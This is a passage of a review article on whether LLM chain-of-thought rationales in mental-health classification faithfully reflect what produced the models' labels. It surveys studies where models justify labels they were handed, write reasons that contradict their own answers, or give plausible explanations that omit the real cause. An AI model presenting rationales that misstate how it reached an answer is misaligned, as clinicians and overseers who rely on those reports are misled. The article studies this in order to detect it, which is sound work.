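# Faithfulness and consistency of chain-of-thought rationales from large language models in mental-health classification

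## The task, the rationale, and what faithful and consistent mean

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's LLaMA, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Since 2023 researchers have used them to classify mental-health text. A researcher gives the model a social media post or an interview transcript with an instruction, called the prompt, and the model returns a label such as "depressed" or "high suicide risk". If the prompt asks for reasons, the model also writes a rationale, which is the text that gives them.

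Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, ran a broad early test of this set-up. Their prompt gave the post, asked whether the poster was likely to suffer from very severe stress (or depression), and ended with "Only return Yes or No, then explain your reasoning step by step." One poster had spent five days running on adrenaline and dreaded the comedown. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) answered "Yes" and gave a paragraph of reasoning that cited the fearful language and the five days of strain.

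Older classifiers return only a label, but in 2023 they were better than LLMs at choosing it. On the stress task, MentalRoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on mental-health text, had a weighted F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 81.8, compared with 71.8 for ChatGPT with a plain prompt. The case for the LLM therefore rested heavily on the rationale, which Yang and colleagues call "a key advantage" over earlier black-box methods. That advantage is mostly lost if the rationale does not reflect what produced the label.

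The usual tasks are detecting stress, depression and suicide risk. *Mental-LLM* (2023) defines six tasks on Reddit data. Four are yes-or-no classifications of stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide risk, and the other two grade depression severity on four levels and suicide risk on five. Other studies use interviews to predict a person's total score on a questionnaire or whether they have a disorder.

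### Where the reference labels come from

Researchers score a model by comparing its label with a reference label that people assigned beforehand. Stress labels often come from crowd workers. For *Dreaddit*, Turcan and McKeown (2019) split Reddit posts into five-sentence segments and had at least five workers judge each one as "Stress", "Not Stress" or "Can't Tell". The majority vote became the label for 3,553 segments. Workers agreed fully on 39% of them, and on another 32% the majority was three in five or less. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. One segment, about a family facing eviction and a vet's bill for a diabetic dog, is labelled "stress" because three of five workers chose that label. Turcan and McKeown wanted to capture stress as a general experience, which is broader than a clinical concept.

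The DepSeverity dataset labels the same posts for depression. Two annotators rated each one minimal, mild, moderate or severe, and a third settled disagreements, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024). In the yes-or-no version of the task, posts rated mild or higher count as depressed.

Suicide-risk labels mostly come from people with clinical training. They apply the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a list of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, to text whose writer they cannot question. In one widely used dataset, four psychiatrists sorted 500 Reddit users into five levels. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit* (2021) explains that two of the levels were added to the scale because the clinical categories did not transfer easily to social media. That study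 left out the users in one of the added levels because annotators disagreed so much about their posts.

Agreement can be much higher than this. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 for 1,200 posts that psychologists and trained assessors scored from 0 to 6. But it matters who the experts are. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), one psychiatrist wrote the severity scheme, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the clinical prompt for the models, while two colleagues from the same department checked reliability. A high score in that study therefore means that a model matched one clinician's reading while using that clinician's own instructions.

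For interviews, the label often comes from the patient's own answers to a questionnaire such as the PHQ-8, which has eight items on depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Each item scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 usually counts as probable depression. Structured diagnostic interviews give a stronger label. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) paired 555 interviews about stressful experiences with diagnoses that trained clinicians had reached in a separate structured interview. There is still a gap between the diagnosis and the text, because the interviews the models received did not ask directly about symptoms. The best model had an accuracy of 0.86 for depression, but answering "No" every time would have scored 0.85, because only 81 of the 555 participants had that diagnosis.

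Most reference labels therefore fall short of a diagnosis. They record a vote, an expert's reading of a text, or a patient's own tally of symptoms. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) notes that the European Psychiatric Association recommends assessing suicide risk through clinical interviews that cover psychological and social functioning. Someone labeling a post can't ask its writer follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues state that model predictions cannot replace psychiatric diagnoses. The models' output tends to obscure this limit. *MiraMind* (2025), a benchmark that tested 20 LLMs on mental-health reasoning, found judgments that were more specific or more certain than the limited evidence supported.

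### Reasons before the label and reasons after it

Write $x$ for the prompt and the patient's text, $c$ for the rationale and $y$ for the label. A model $M$ that gives its reasons first generates

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c),$$

and a model that gives its label first generates

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim M(\cdot \mid x, y).$$

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. In the second arrangement the label exists before the first word of the rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced it. (It could still happen to describe the cause correctly. It just was not part of the cause.)

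The phrase "step by step" can describe prompts that ask for reasoning before the label or after it. The prompt from Yang and colleagues asks for Yes or No first, so the model reasons after giving the label. This order helps explain why adding the step-by-step instruction barely changed the stress score (70.9 against 71.8). A further instruction to consider the poster's emotions raised the score to 74.8. That gain has to come from the wording of the prompt, because the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the label. Zhu and colleagues used the opposite order, asking for a brief clinical rationale and then Yes or No.

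A chain of thought is a rationale that the model writes step by step before the label. It can influence the label and sometimes makes it more accurate. *Cognitive-Mental-LLM* (2025) found that reasoning prompts beat direct prediction on several Reddit mental-health datasets. But that does not make the rationale a report of what decided the label. In the first pair of expressions above, $y$ depends on both $x$ and $c$. The whole post is still in the model's input when it generates the label, so a word in the post can affect the label directly rather than through the rationale.

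There is direct evidence that this happens, though from other kinds of task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the activations of five small models at the last token before the chain of thought and used a linear classifier to predict the final answer from them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was above 0.99 for every model when the question was whether some social behaviour is acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning also helped accuracy most. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task.

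In the same experiments, Cox and colleagues swapped in a misleading chain of thought. On one task, this flipped more than half of every model's answers, even though the models did not need a chain of thought to answer it. So changing a rationale can change the answer even when the original answer did not come from the rationale. None of the four tasks concerns mental health. Judging stress in a short post looks more like the social task than like logical deduction, so models may also reach an answer early there, but this is a guess based on resemblance.

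### Six properties

Studies in this field measure six different things, often under overlapping names.

| Property | Question | What a check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the rationale convince a human reader? | The rationale and the reader's judgment |
| Groundedness | Do its statements about the patient appear in the patient's own words? | The rationale and the patient's text |
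| Rationale-label agreement | Does the rationale support the label that came with it? | The rationale and the label |
| Faithfulness | How far does the rationale report what actually led the model to the label? | The rationale and the model's computation |
| Run consistency | Do the same prompt and text give the same label and reasons again? | Repeated outputs |
| Prompt sensitivity | How much do labels or reasons change when only the wording or answer format changes? | Outputs under different prompts |

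Studies blur the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness more often than any other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human ratings of an explanation can measure only plausibility, because a person who could see whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against using reference labels to test faithfulness, because a rationale can accurately describe why a model chose the wrong label.

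Groundedness and agreement are easier to check, and a rationale can have one without the other. Ye and Durrett call them "factuality" and "consistency" (their "consistency" has nothing to do with repeated runs). On a synthetic reading task where InstructGPT gave its answer first, 95.2% of its explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% were true to the passage. A grounded rationale can also draw the wrong conclusion from what the patient said. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), annotators answered separate questions about whether each claim in a rationale was grounded and whether the model had drawn the right conclusion.

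Faithfulness is the only one of the six that refers to what happens inside the model, which is why it is so hard to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide it into four requirements: the steps must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on them (causal dependence), no critical factor may be missing (completeness), and the reasoning should meet normal standards such as logic (soundness). They apply soundness less strictly because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

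Researchers disagree about whether a faithful rationale must be complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any account in ordinary language compresses a computation spread across the whole network, so a missing factor may show only that the account is incomplete, and what it does contain could still be true. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they require a rationale to describe only the causally important internal steps. The remaining dispute is about whether a rationale is unfaithful or just incomplete when it omits something decisive but is otherwise accurate. Either way, the omission is serious for a clinician. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which is useful because nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

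Correct answers can come with unfaithful reasoning. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. The experts judged the chain of thought unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. These figures need some care because, as Shen and colleagues say, a model's internal reasoning is unobservable. The experts looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they were judging the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used automatic metrics on 150 medical exam questions, similarly found that correct answers often had even lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones.

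### One post, six checks

Take an invented post:

> This is my third week of barely sleeping. I sit in lectures and nothing goes in. My flatmates keep asking me out and I keep saying no, I don't enjoy any of it now. My sister had all this last year and they put her on sertraline.

Suppose a model returns this:

> The poster reports three weeks of poor sleep, trouble concentrating and loss of interest in going out. These are recognised symptoms of depression. Label: depressed.

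The rationale is plausible, since most clinicians would accept it. It is grounded, since each of the three symptoms has its own sentence in the post. It also agrees with the label.

Suppose that replacing "sertraline", the name of an antidepressant, with "a waiting list" changes the label to "not depressed". Suppose also that the label stays "depressed" when we restore the word and delete the first three sentences instead. The label then depended on the name of a drug that somebody else takes, and the rationale never mentions it. We need both edits to judge the rationale unfaithful. The first alone shows an omission, which Zaman and Srivastava might call incompleteness. The second shows that the stated reasons made no difference, so the rationale is unfaithful even on a generous reading.

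The label may well be right for this poster, which makes the fault hard to spot. It would show up in a post by a cheerful student who mentions a sister's prescription in passing. A clinician who checked the three symptoms against the post would be checking something the label was not based on.

If the model answers "depressed" in ten more runs of the original prompt and cites the same three symptoms each time, its run consistency is perfect, but the rationale is unfaithful in all ten runs. Repetition cannot expose the problem because the drug name is in the post each time. If the model is then asked to rate the severity of the same post from 0 to 3, instead of answering yes or no, and it gives a 0, it is also prompt-sensitive. The output has then passed four checks and failed two, but a study that measured only the first three properties would have rated it excellent.

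Rationales can also be faithful without being consistent. LLMs normally pick each token at random from a weighted list, so an early difference in wording can send a chain of thought in another direction. Imagine a second model that ignores the drug name. In one run, its chain of thought starts from the lost enjoyment and ends at "depressed". In the next, it starts from the fact that the poster still goes to lectures and has friends who ask after them, and ends at "not depressed". If an experimenter edits either chain of thought, the label changes to match. Each rationale is therefore faithful to its own run, even though the two labels contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 Mini missed a case of anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its rationale often listed the symptoms alongside signs of coping and social support. They warn that this pattern in the text is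 not direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

Reducing the randomness would make the second model's rationales more consistent but no more faithful. The two properties are still somewhat related. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind many tests, that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. If the label stays the same while the reasons keep changing, that is evidence against the faithfulness of the reasons. Stable reasons don't support faithfulness in the same way, as the first model shows.

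### Ji and colleagues on interpretability

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Large Language Models in Mental Health Applications*, objected early on that a generated explanation does not make a model interpretable. They separate three terms that much of the literature mixes up. Interpretability is a characteristic of the model itself, explainability refers to the methods people use to explain a model, and explanations are the justifications a user receives. An LLM that writes a paragraph about lost sleep has supplied an explanation, but its inner workings remain opaque. The same opaque process produced the paragraph, so a user may fairly ask why the model wrote that one and not another.

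Their further grounds are that such explanations can be unfaithful or invented, and that the predictions are unstable, with accuracy shifting even when a prompt swaps one adjective of severity for another. They call for inherently interpretable models to handle parts of the decision, with the LLM as the user interface. Their analogy is the PHQ-9, the nine-item version of the questionnaire described above. Anyone can see how a PHQ-9 total arises, because it is the sum of nine answers. (Proposals to have an LLM fill in a structured form aim at something similar.)

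Four of the five people who made this argument had also worked on the Yang study, which had "interpretable" in its title and concluded that ChatGPT's explanations approached human quality. The argument therefore reads partly as a correction of their own vocabulary, and they say they do not mean to dismiss research on self-explanation. The habit they objected to has continued. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims relied on the chain of thought as evidence of how the model works.

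The argument seems logically right and needs no experiment, but an opaque model could still write rationales that track its labels most of the time. Whether it does has to be measured. The vocabulary is also not standard. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as do Barez and colleagues. The remedy would need testing too. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified, citing the example of attention weights, the numbers that show how strongly a model links one word to another. Researchers had taken these for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

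## What expert readers say about the rationales, and whether they match the labels

The simplest way to assess a rationale is to ask someone who knows the field to judge it. In 2023, Yang and colleagues collected explanations from ChatGPT and InstructGPT-3, an older and smaller OpenAI model, for 121 posts that both models had labelled correctly. They added 42 explanations that ChatGPT had written for wrong labels, which brought its total to 163. Three annotators scored every explanation from 0 to 3, and a domain expert then checked the scores. The annotators and domain experts were all doctoral students (the domain experts in quantitative psychology), not practising clinicians.

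The annotators gave each explanation an overall score and separate scores for fluency, reliability and completeness. A fluent explanation was coherent and free of errors. A reliable one rested on facts in the post and reasoned soundly from them. To judge reliability, the annotators had a list of symptoms in order of importance, with suicidal thoughts at the top. A complete explanation covered everything relevant in the post.

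When its label was right, ChatGPT averaged almost 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability and over 2.5 for completeness. InstructGPT-3 averaged less than 1 for fluency and less than 0.5 for completeness on the same posts, although its labels were also correct. When ChatGPT's label was wrong, its fluency hardly changed, but its average completeness fell below 2 and more than half of its explanations scored below 1 for reliability. In one example of faulty reasoning, the poster describes a woman who can't leave an unfaithful boyfriend because he would block her online. ChatGPT answered that the poster was likely to be very severely stressed and cited the fear of being blocked as one reason, although that fear was the woman's.

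Yang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's explanations of correct labels are at human level. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the rating scale defined a 3 as approaching human performance and the annotators did not score any human-written explanations for comparison. The annotators also agreed less about the reliability (Fleiss's kappa 0.58) and completeness (0.40) of these explanations than about their fluency (0.95). For explanations of wrong labels, the kappa for reliability was only 0.34.

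Like other human ratings, these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they can penalise a faithful explanation. For example, if ChatGPT labelled a post "stressed" because the poster swears, and its explanation gave that reason, an annotator following the criteria should mark the explanation down.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the annotators. BART-score, which uses a language model to estimate how well one text matches another, performed best. Its correlation with the annotators' overall scores was 0.43 for explanations of correct labels and -0.04 for explanations of wrong ones. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 42 explanations, but it suggests that BART-score may be uninformative when the label is wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful. Later work used BART-score to judge thousands of explanations.

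### Right labels with poor reasons, and the reverse

In *Mental-LLM*, Xu, Yao and colleagues looked more closely at a few examples by adding "Provide reasons step by step" to their prompt and comparing GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Alpaca (a small open model built on LLaMA) and FLAN-T5 (an open model tuned for solving tasks).

One poster feels trapped by a long housing contract and has just heard that an ex who sounds abusive wants to meet. All four models correctly answered that the poster was stressed, so a study that checked only the labels would have scored them all as correct. Xu and colleagues judged the reasons from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be of expert quality. FLAN-T5 wrote only that the poster was stressed about the lease and the ex. Alpaca gave five reasons. Two were accurate, two were invented (that the poster was relying on others for help, and that they feared for their own safety and a friend's),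 and one was about how the post's language might affect readers.

Another post shows the reverse. The poster says they get nervous before job interviews they care about, even though they know other chances will come, and asks what people think. The reference label is "not stressed", but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and FLAN-T5 all answered "yes" and treated the poster's account of past nerves as evidence of their present state. Xu and colleagues warn that these explanations read smoothly and logically, and would mislead anyone who had not seen the post. Alpaca answered "no", but they fault its reasons too, for missing the main theme. The other three models' answers and reasons are arguably defensible, though, because the poster also mentions feeling anxious while just going upstairs, and the reference label comes from a vote of crowd workers.

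Xu and colleagues present all this as a case study. They say that a systematic evaluation would have cost too much and that they are not claiming some models reason better than others, although they then rank GPT-4 first. Hand-picked examples can show that these failures happen, but not how often.

The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca and FLAN-T5 on posts paired only with labels. The resulting models beat the best GPT-4 prompt by 4.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, but they could no longer give reasons when asked. This suggests that writing reasons is a separate skill from choosing labels, and that training can remove it or, as the next project showed, add it. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4's own reasons are faithful.

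### Explanations written to order

In *MentalLLaMA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained open models to give both labels and reasons. They had plenty of labelled posts but almost no explanations to train on. They gathered 105,000 examples from ten datasets covering eight tasks, from detecting depression to naming the cause of someone's stress. Domain experts wrote 35 explanations for each dataset, and ChatGPT wrote explanations for all the examples, with a few of the experts' explanations in its prompt. Each training text consisted of the label, the word "Reasoning:", and the explanation. The team fine-tuned three versions of LLaMA-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on about 72,000 of these texts and called the results MentaLLaMA.

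According to the paper, the prompt for each explanation gave ChatGPT the instructions, the experts' examples and the reference label assigned to the post. The label was included to make ChatGPT produce correct explanations. ChatGPT was therefore justifying a label it had been given.

ChatGPT sometimes disagreed with the label it was given. One Twitter post that asked how soon a pregnancy test would work was labeled "PTSD", and ChatGPT responded that the label was wrong and that the post showed no mental disorder. The experts corrected cases like this by hand. But in seven of the ten datasets, ChatGPT agreed with more than 90% of the labels. One of the seven was CLPsych15, a yes-or-no depression task on which ChatGPT had an F1 of only 61.6 when it chose the label itself, even with expert examples. F1 and agreement are different measures, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap. In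 many cases, ChatGPT must have written a rationale supporting a label that it would not have chosen on its own.

A comparison in the same paper indicates how hard this is to see in the text. For 350 posts, the team had ChatGPT write explanations with no help, with expert examples, and with expert examples plus the label, then used BART-score to measure how close each version came to the experts' own. The expert examples helped on most datasets, but adding the label made little further difference. The team took this to mean that labels add little to quality. It also means that the score could hardly be used to distinguish a model's explanation of its own answer from its defence of an answer it was given.

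### Predicting the label from the explanation alone

The team also wanted to check that the explanations supported their labels, which they called consistency (rationale-label agreement, in the terms used here). Reading 105,000 explanations was out of the question, so they automated the check. They cut each text at the word "Reasoning:" and trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the post:

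$$\hat{y} = \text{MentalBERT}(c)$$

If explanations support their labels, a classifier should be able to work out the label for an explanation it has not seen before. The classifier used here was MentalBERT, a small language model trained on mental-health text. Its weighted F1 was above 93.5 on every dataset. On the experts' own explanations, it scored over 94 on nine of the ten datasets and 86.6 on the other, a dataset on causes of stress where categories such as "School" and "Work" are easy to confuse.

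These scores are less impressive than they look, because an explanation can contain the label. In an example from the earlier ratings study, ChatGPT finished its reasoning about a poster who had just lost their job by stating that "Jobs and career" was the most fitting label. A classifier can predict the label from that phrase without using the rest of the reasoning. The classifier also learned from the same labels it had to predict, so it could exploit any wording that ChatGPT habitually used with a given label, whether or not that wording was a good reason. Testing on the experts' explanations partly guards against this, but ChatGPT had imitated some of them, so the two sets are not really independent.

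Because ChatGPT was given the label in advance, high agreement is what we would expect from a model that follows instructions. The test was a reasonable way to filter obvious mismatches out of the training data, but it provides no evidence about how any model reached a label.

Some models in the benchmark did not answer in the standard format, so the team later also used the classifiers to decide which label each response amounted to. As a result, the benchmark would not necessarily detect a contradiction if a model stated one label and argued for another.

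### What the student model can learn

MentaLLaMA is a student model, meaning that it learned from text that a larger model wrote. Write $y^*$ for the reference label and $c^*$ for ChatGPT's explanation of it. Because the label comes first, the quantity that training minimises splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(c^* \mid x, y^*), \qquad c^* \sim \text{ChatGPT}(\cdot \mid x, y^*)$$

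Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns. The first part trains the student to choose the annotators' label, and the second trains it to write what ChatGPT would write in defence of that label. Neither part compares the explanation with the computation the student used to choose the label. If the name of an antidepressant is a good predictor of "depressed", the first part rewards the student for using the name, while the second still rewards it for writing about sleep and mood.

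The student can still learn which symptoms experts tend to mention, how to point to evidence in a post, and how to write an explanation that fits its label. It can't learn why the annotators chose their labels or how ChatGPT would have classified the posts, because ChatGPT was given the labels without the annotators' reasons. Nearly every training example argues for its label, so the student gets little practice at expressing doubt and mostly learns to justify its own mistakes too. Some of its rationales may still be faithful, if the words that affect its label happen to be the ones ChatGPT tends to cite, but the training does nothing to make this happen.

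Human ratings are consistent with this. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology scored 200 explanations from ChatGPT and 200 from the largest MentaLLaMA model, again from 0 to 3. They rated consistency with the label, reliability, and "professionality", meaning how well the explanation covers clinically important symptoms. MentaLLaMA averaged over 2.2 on each criterion. It was about level with ChatGPT on consistency and reliability but well behind on professionality, so it seems to have learned the form of a good explanation better than the clinical knowledge.

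### "Yes", followed by reasons for "no"

When ChatGPT is given a label and asked to explain it, the explanation will usually agree with the label, but agreement is less certain when a model chooses the label itself. In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment*, Zhang, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. They asked the same about metastatic cancer in a second dataset. GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" and then gave brief reasons. Neither condition is a mental-health label of the kind used in the other studies here, but the set-up is the same.

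GPT-4's reasons sometimes contradicted its answer. For one patient, it answered "Yes" and then explained that the patient was alert and oriented, with no sign of the deficits typical of cognitive impairment. In most of the contradictions, as in this one, the answer was "Yes" but the reasons implied "No". The researchers tried five prompts, counted the contradictions, and then scored GPT-4 again after replacing each contradicted answer with the one its reasons implied. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

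| Prompt | Impairment: contradictions in 87 | F1, as answered → from reasons | Cancer: contradictions in 188 | F1, as answered → from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 10 | 0.667 → 0.788 | 7 | 0.467 → 0.520 |
| Role of a healthcare professional | 2 | 0.808 → 0.840 | 3 | 0.700 → 0.743 |
| Role of a specialist, with rules for "Yes" and "No" | 0 | 0.828 → 0.828 | 3 | 0.667 → 0.743 |
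| Comprehensive review of the history | 4 | 0.852 → 0.912 | 15 | 0.577 → 0.649 |
| Definition of the condition | 10 | 0.727 → 0.821 | 18 | 0.552 → 0.800 |

Labels read from the model's reasons were usually more accurate than its answers. The largest gain came from the cancer prompt that included a definition, where precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) rose from 0.400 to 0.727 and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds) stayed at 0.889. These figures imply that practically all 18 answers that the reasons contradicted were false alarms. But with the comprehensive-review prompt for cancer, recall fell from 0.833 to 0.667, so labels read from the reasons missed more patients who had cancer.

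GPT-4 had a higher F1 on four of the five cognitive-impairment prompts when they did not ask for reasons. The comprehensive-review prompt, for example, had scored 0.964 without that request. For three of the prompts, even the corrected labels were worse than the ones GPT-4 gave when it was not asked for reasons. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but asking for reasons seems to have made the answers worse, and reading the label from the reasons then recovered part of the loss.

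Zhang, Vemulapalli and colleagues suggest several causes. In some cases GPT-4 described a future risk of the condition rather than a current diagnosis, and in others it may have misread the text. The order of the output probably matters too, since GPT-4 answered before going through the evidence in writing, but they did not test this.

If GPT-4 answers "Yes" and then gives an argument for "No", that argument can't be an account of why it answered "Yes". Checking for such contradictions can therefore catch some unfaithful rationales. It can't show that the rest are faithful, because a model can also produce a matching argument that only justifies the label it has already written.

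### Expert reviews from 2025 and 2026

*MentalGLM Series* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used much the same design as MentaLLaMA, but with posts from Chinese social media. GPT-4 wrote explanations for 9,251 examples, again with the true label in its prompt, and the team used them to fine-tune a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were to rate suicide risk as high or low, identify distorted patterns of thinking, and trace the path from an event to a person's beliefs and reactions.

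In Zhai and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with 99% of the labels for distorted thinking when it was given them in advance, but its F1 was only 40 when it had to choose the labels itself with a few examples as a guide. Part of that gap arises because there are twelve categories and a post can belong to several, which makes it easier to recognise a right answer than to find one. Still, an explanation from GPT-4 was clearly no sign that it would have chosen the label itself. Zhai and colleagues also repeated the test in which a classifier predicts the label from the explanation, and got an F1 above 98 on all three tasks. They interpret this cautiously, saying that the test assesses whether a model can find stable patterns in the data.

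Two doctoral students in psychology rated 100 explanations from GPT-4 and 100 from the fine-tuned chat model, MentalGLM-chat. MentalGLM-chat averaged higher than GPT-4 for consistency (2.73 vs. 2.53) and reliability (2.57 vs. 2.30), but lower for professionality (1.92 vs. 2.03). Zhai and colleagues conclude that their model's explanations are better overall than those of GPT-4, the model it learned from. They may be right, but the raters did not compare the two models on the same posts, and the differences are modest for a sample of this size. Only 14 of MentalGLM-chat's 100 explanations were about suicide risk, where a misleading rationale could do the most harm.

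In *MLlm-DR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score each item of a depression questionnaire from an interview transcript and features of the patient's voice and face. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales, and its prompt included the score that the patient had given. Three assessors with mental-health backgrounds and formal training from physicians reviewed 100 samples of the output. For Chinese interviews, they fully agreed with 77% of the rationales, found 14% reasonable and rejected 9%. For English interviews, the figures were 64%, 19% and 17%.

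In this study, "fully agree" meant that the assessor would have made the same assessment, so the rating reflects the model's conclusion at least as much as its reasons. The assessors were also not an especially reliable standard. When they scored the English interviews, their scores differed from the patients' questionnaire scores by 3.94 points on average, compared with 3.41 for the model.

MLlm-DR's rationales may also be accurate about what the patient said but leave out something that changed the score, and assessors could not detect the omission by reading them. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales from the dialogue, so they explain each score by the patient's words. But the model also uses voice and face, and these affect its results. On the English interviews, its F1 for depression was 0.79 with them and 0.71 without.

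*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on social media posts. To find the most "clinically faithful" prompts, the researchers worked with clinical experts to review the output of seven candidates for relevance, coherence and fit with expert reasoning, and kept the best prompt of each type. This is a sensible way to get explanations that clinicians will like. But "faithful" here means faithful to how experts reason, and a prompt chosen this way could just as well be one that makes the model better at sounding like an expert.

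In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), which covers dementia rather than mental health, eight speech-language pathologists rated how far they agreed with explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for ten samples. They saw each transcript along with the person's cognitive test score and diagnosis. This let them judge whether an explanation made sense for that patient, but it may also have made them more receptive to any explanation that pointed towards the diagnosis they already knew.

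### What a reader's judgment can settle

Larger panels and more experienced clinicians would make these ratings more precise. They would not turn them into evidence of faithfulness, and the reason is almost mechanical. A rater sees the post $x$, the rationale $c$ and the label $y$, so the rating can depend only on those three things:

$$r = R(x, c, y)$$

Whether a rationale is faithful also depends on the model that produced it. In the case of the student whose sister is on sertraline, one model might rely on the symptoms and another on the drug name, yet both could write the same paragraph about the symptoms. Raters must give both paragraphs the same score, although only the first model's is faithful. The classifier test uses even less information, because its only inputs are $c$ and $y$. Only an intervention, such as deleting the drug name, can distinguish the two models.

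Good clinical reasons are weak evidence about what produced a model's label, because the studies above found several mismatches between reasons and labels. InstructGPT-3 chose correct labels but wrote nearly worthless explanations of them, ChatGPT justified labels that it would not have chosen, and GPT-4 wrote explanations that contradicted its own answers. Still, a model that can pick out the right symptoms has at least represented them somewhere, and it would be odd if they never influenced its labels.

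Ratings are still useful for identifying models that overlook suicidal thoughts or invent symptoms. Such models would be unsuitable for clinicians even if their rationales were perfectly faithful. Ratings are also useful for checking whether a rationale is a good guide to the post. A clinician who uses the rationale to find the relevant passages, then reads them and makes their own judgment, doesn't much need to know what caused the model's label.

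The risk is greater for a clinician who reads only the rationale. Yang and colleagues' annotators rated rationales about equally fluent whether the label was right or wrong, so fluency doesn't indicate whether a label is right. The annotators could identify the unreliable explanations because they also had the post. Even with the post, a single score for a whole paragraph can hide one false statement among several true ones, so some researchers now have annotators check each claim separately.

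## Checking each claim against the patient's words

To check a rationale claim by claim, a reviewer splits it into separate statements, finds the passage in the patient's text that each one rests on, and then judges separately whether the patient said it and whether the model drew the right conclusion from it. For example, a rationale might read, "The patient mentions poor concentration, which suggests PTSD." The patient may well have mentioned it, but people also concentrate badly when they are depressed or short of sleep, so the inference to PTSD can be wrong even if the symptom is reported accurately.

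### Claims from the PTSD interviews

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues used this method in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*. Their 1,437 participants were all responders to the 2001 World Trade Center attack. Each sat in a private room and answered on-screen questions, such as "How are you?", for an average of seven and a half minutes. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist, which asks about 17 symptoms and gives a total score between 17 and 85. Eleven models then estimated that score from transcripts of the participants' answers.

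Two graduate students in clinical psychology also estimated participants' questionnaire totals from 187 transcripts. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.96), but their estimates correlated only 0.44 with the participants' own totals. On the same transcripts, the correlation was 0.53 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 0.59 for GPT-5. People presumably report things on a questionnaire that they don't mention in a few minutes of talk. A rationale can therefore be accurate about everything in the transcript even when the score it accompanies is far from the participant's own total.

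The claim check used the rationales that LLaMA-3.1-70B had written for 50 transcripts. GPT-5 split each rationale into claims, keeping the original wording and leaving out the final score. This produced 359 claims, about seven per rationale. Three trained graduate students then judged every claim while able to see the full transcript and the model's score.

| Question | Majority verdict | Share of claims |
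|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's words support the claim? | Yes, the patient said it directly | 88.9% |
| | Yes, as a reasonable inference | 6.4% |
| | No | 3.6% |
| | No majority | 1.1% |
| Is the model's inference right? | Correct | 88.6% |
| | Incorrect | 11.4% |

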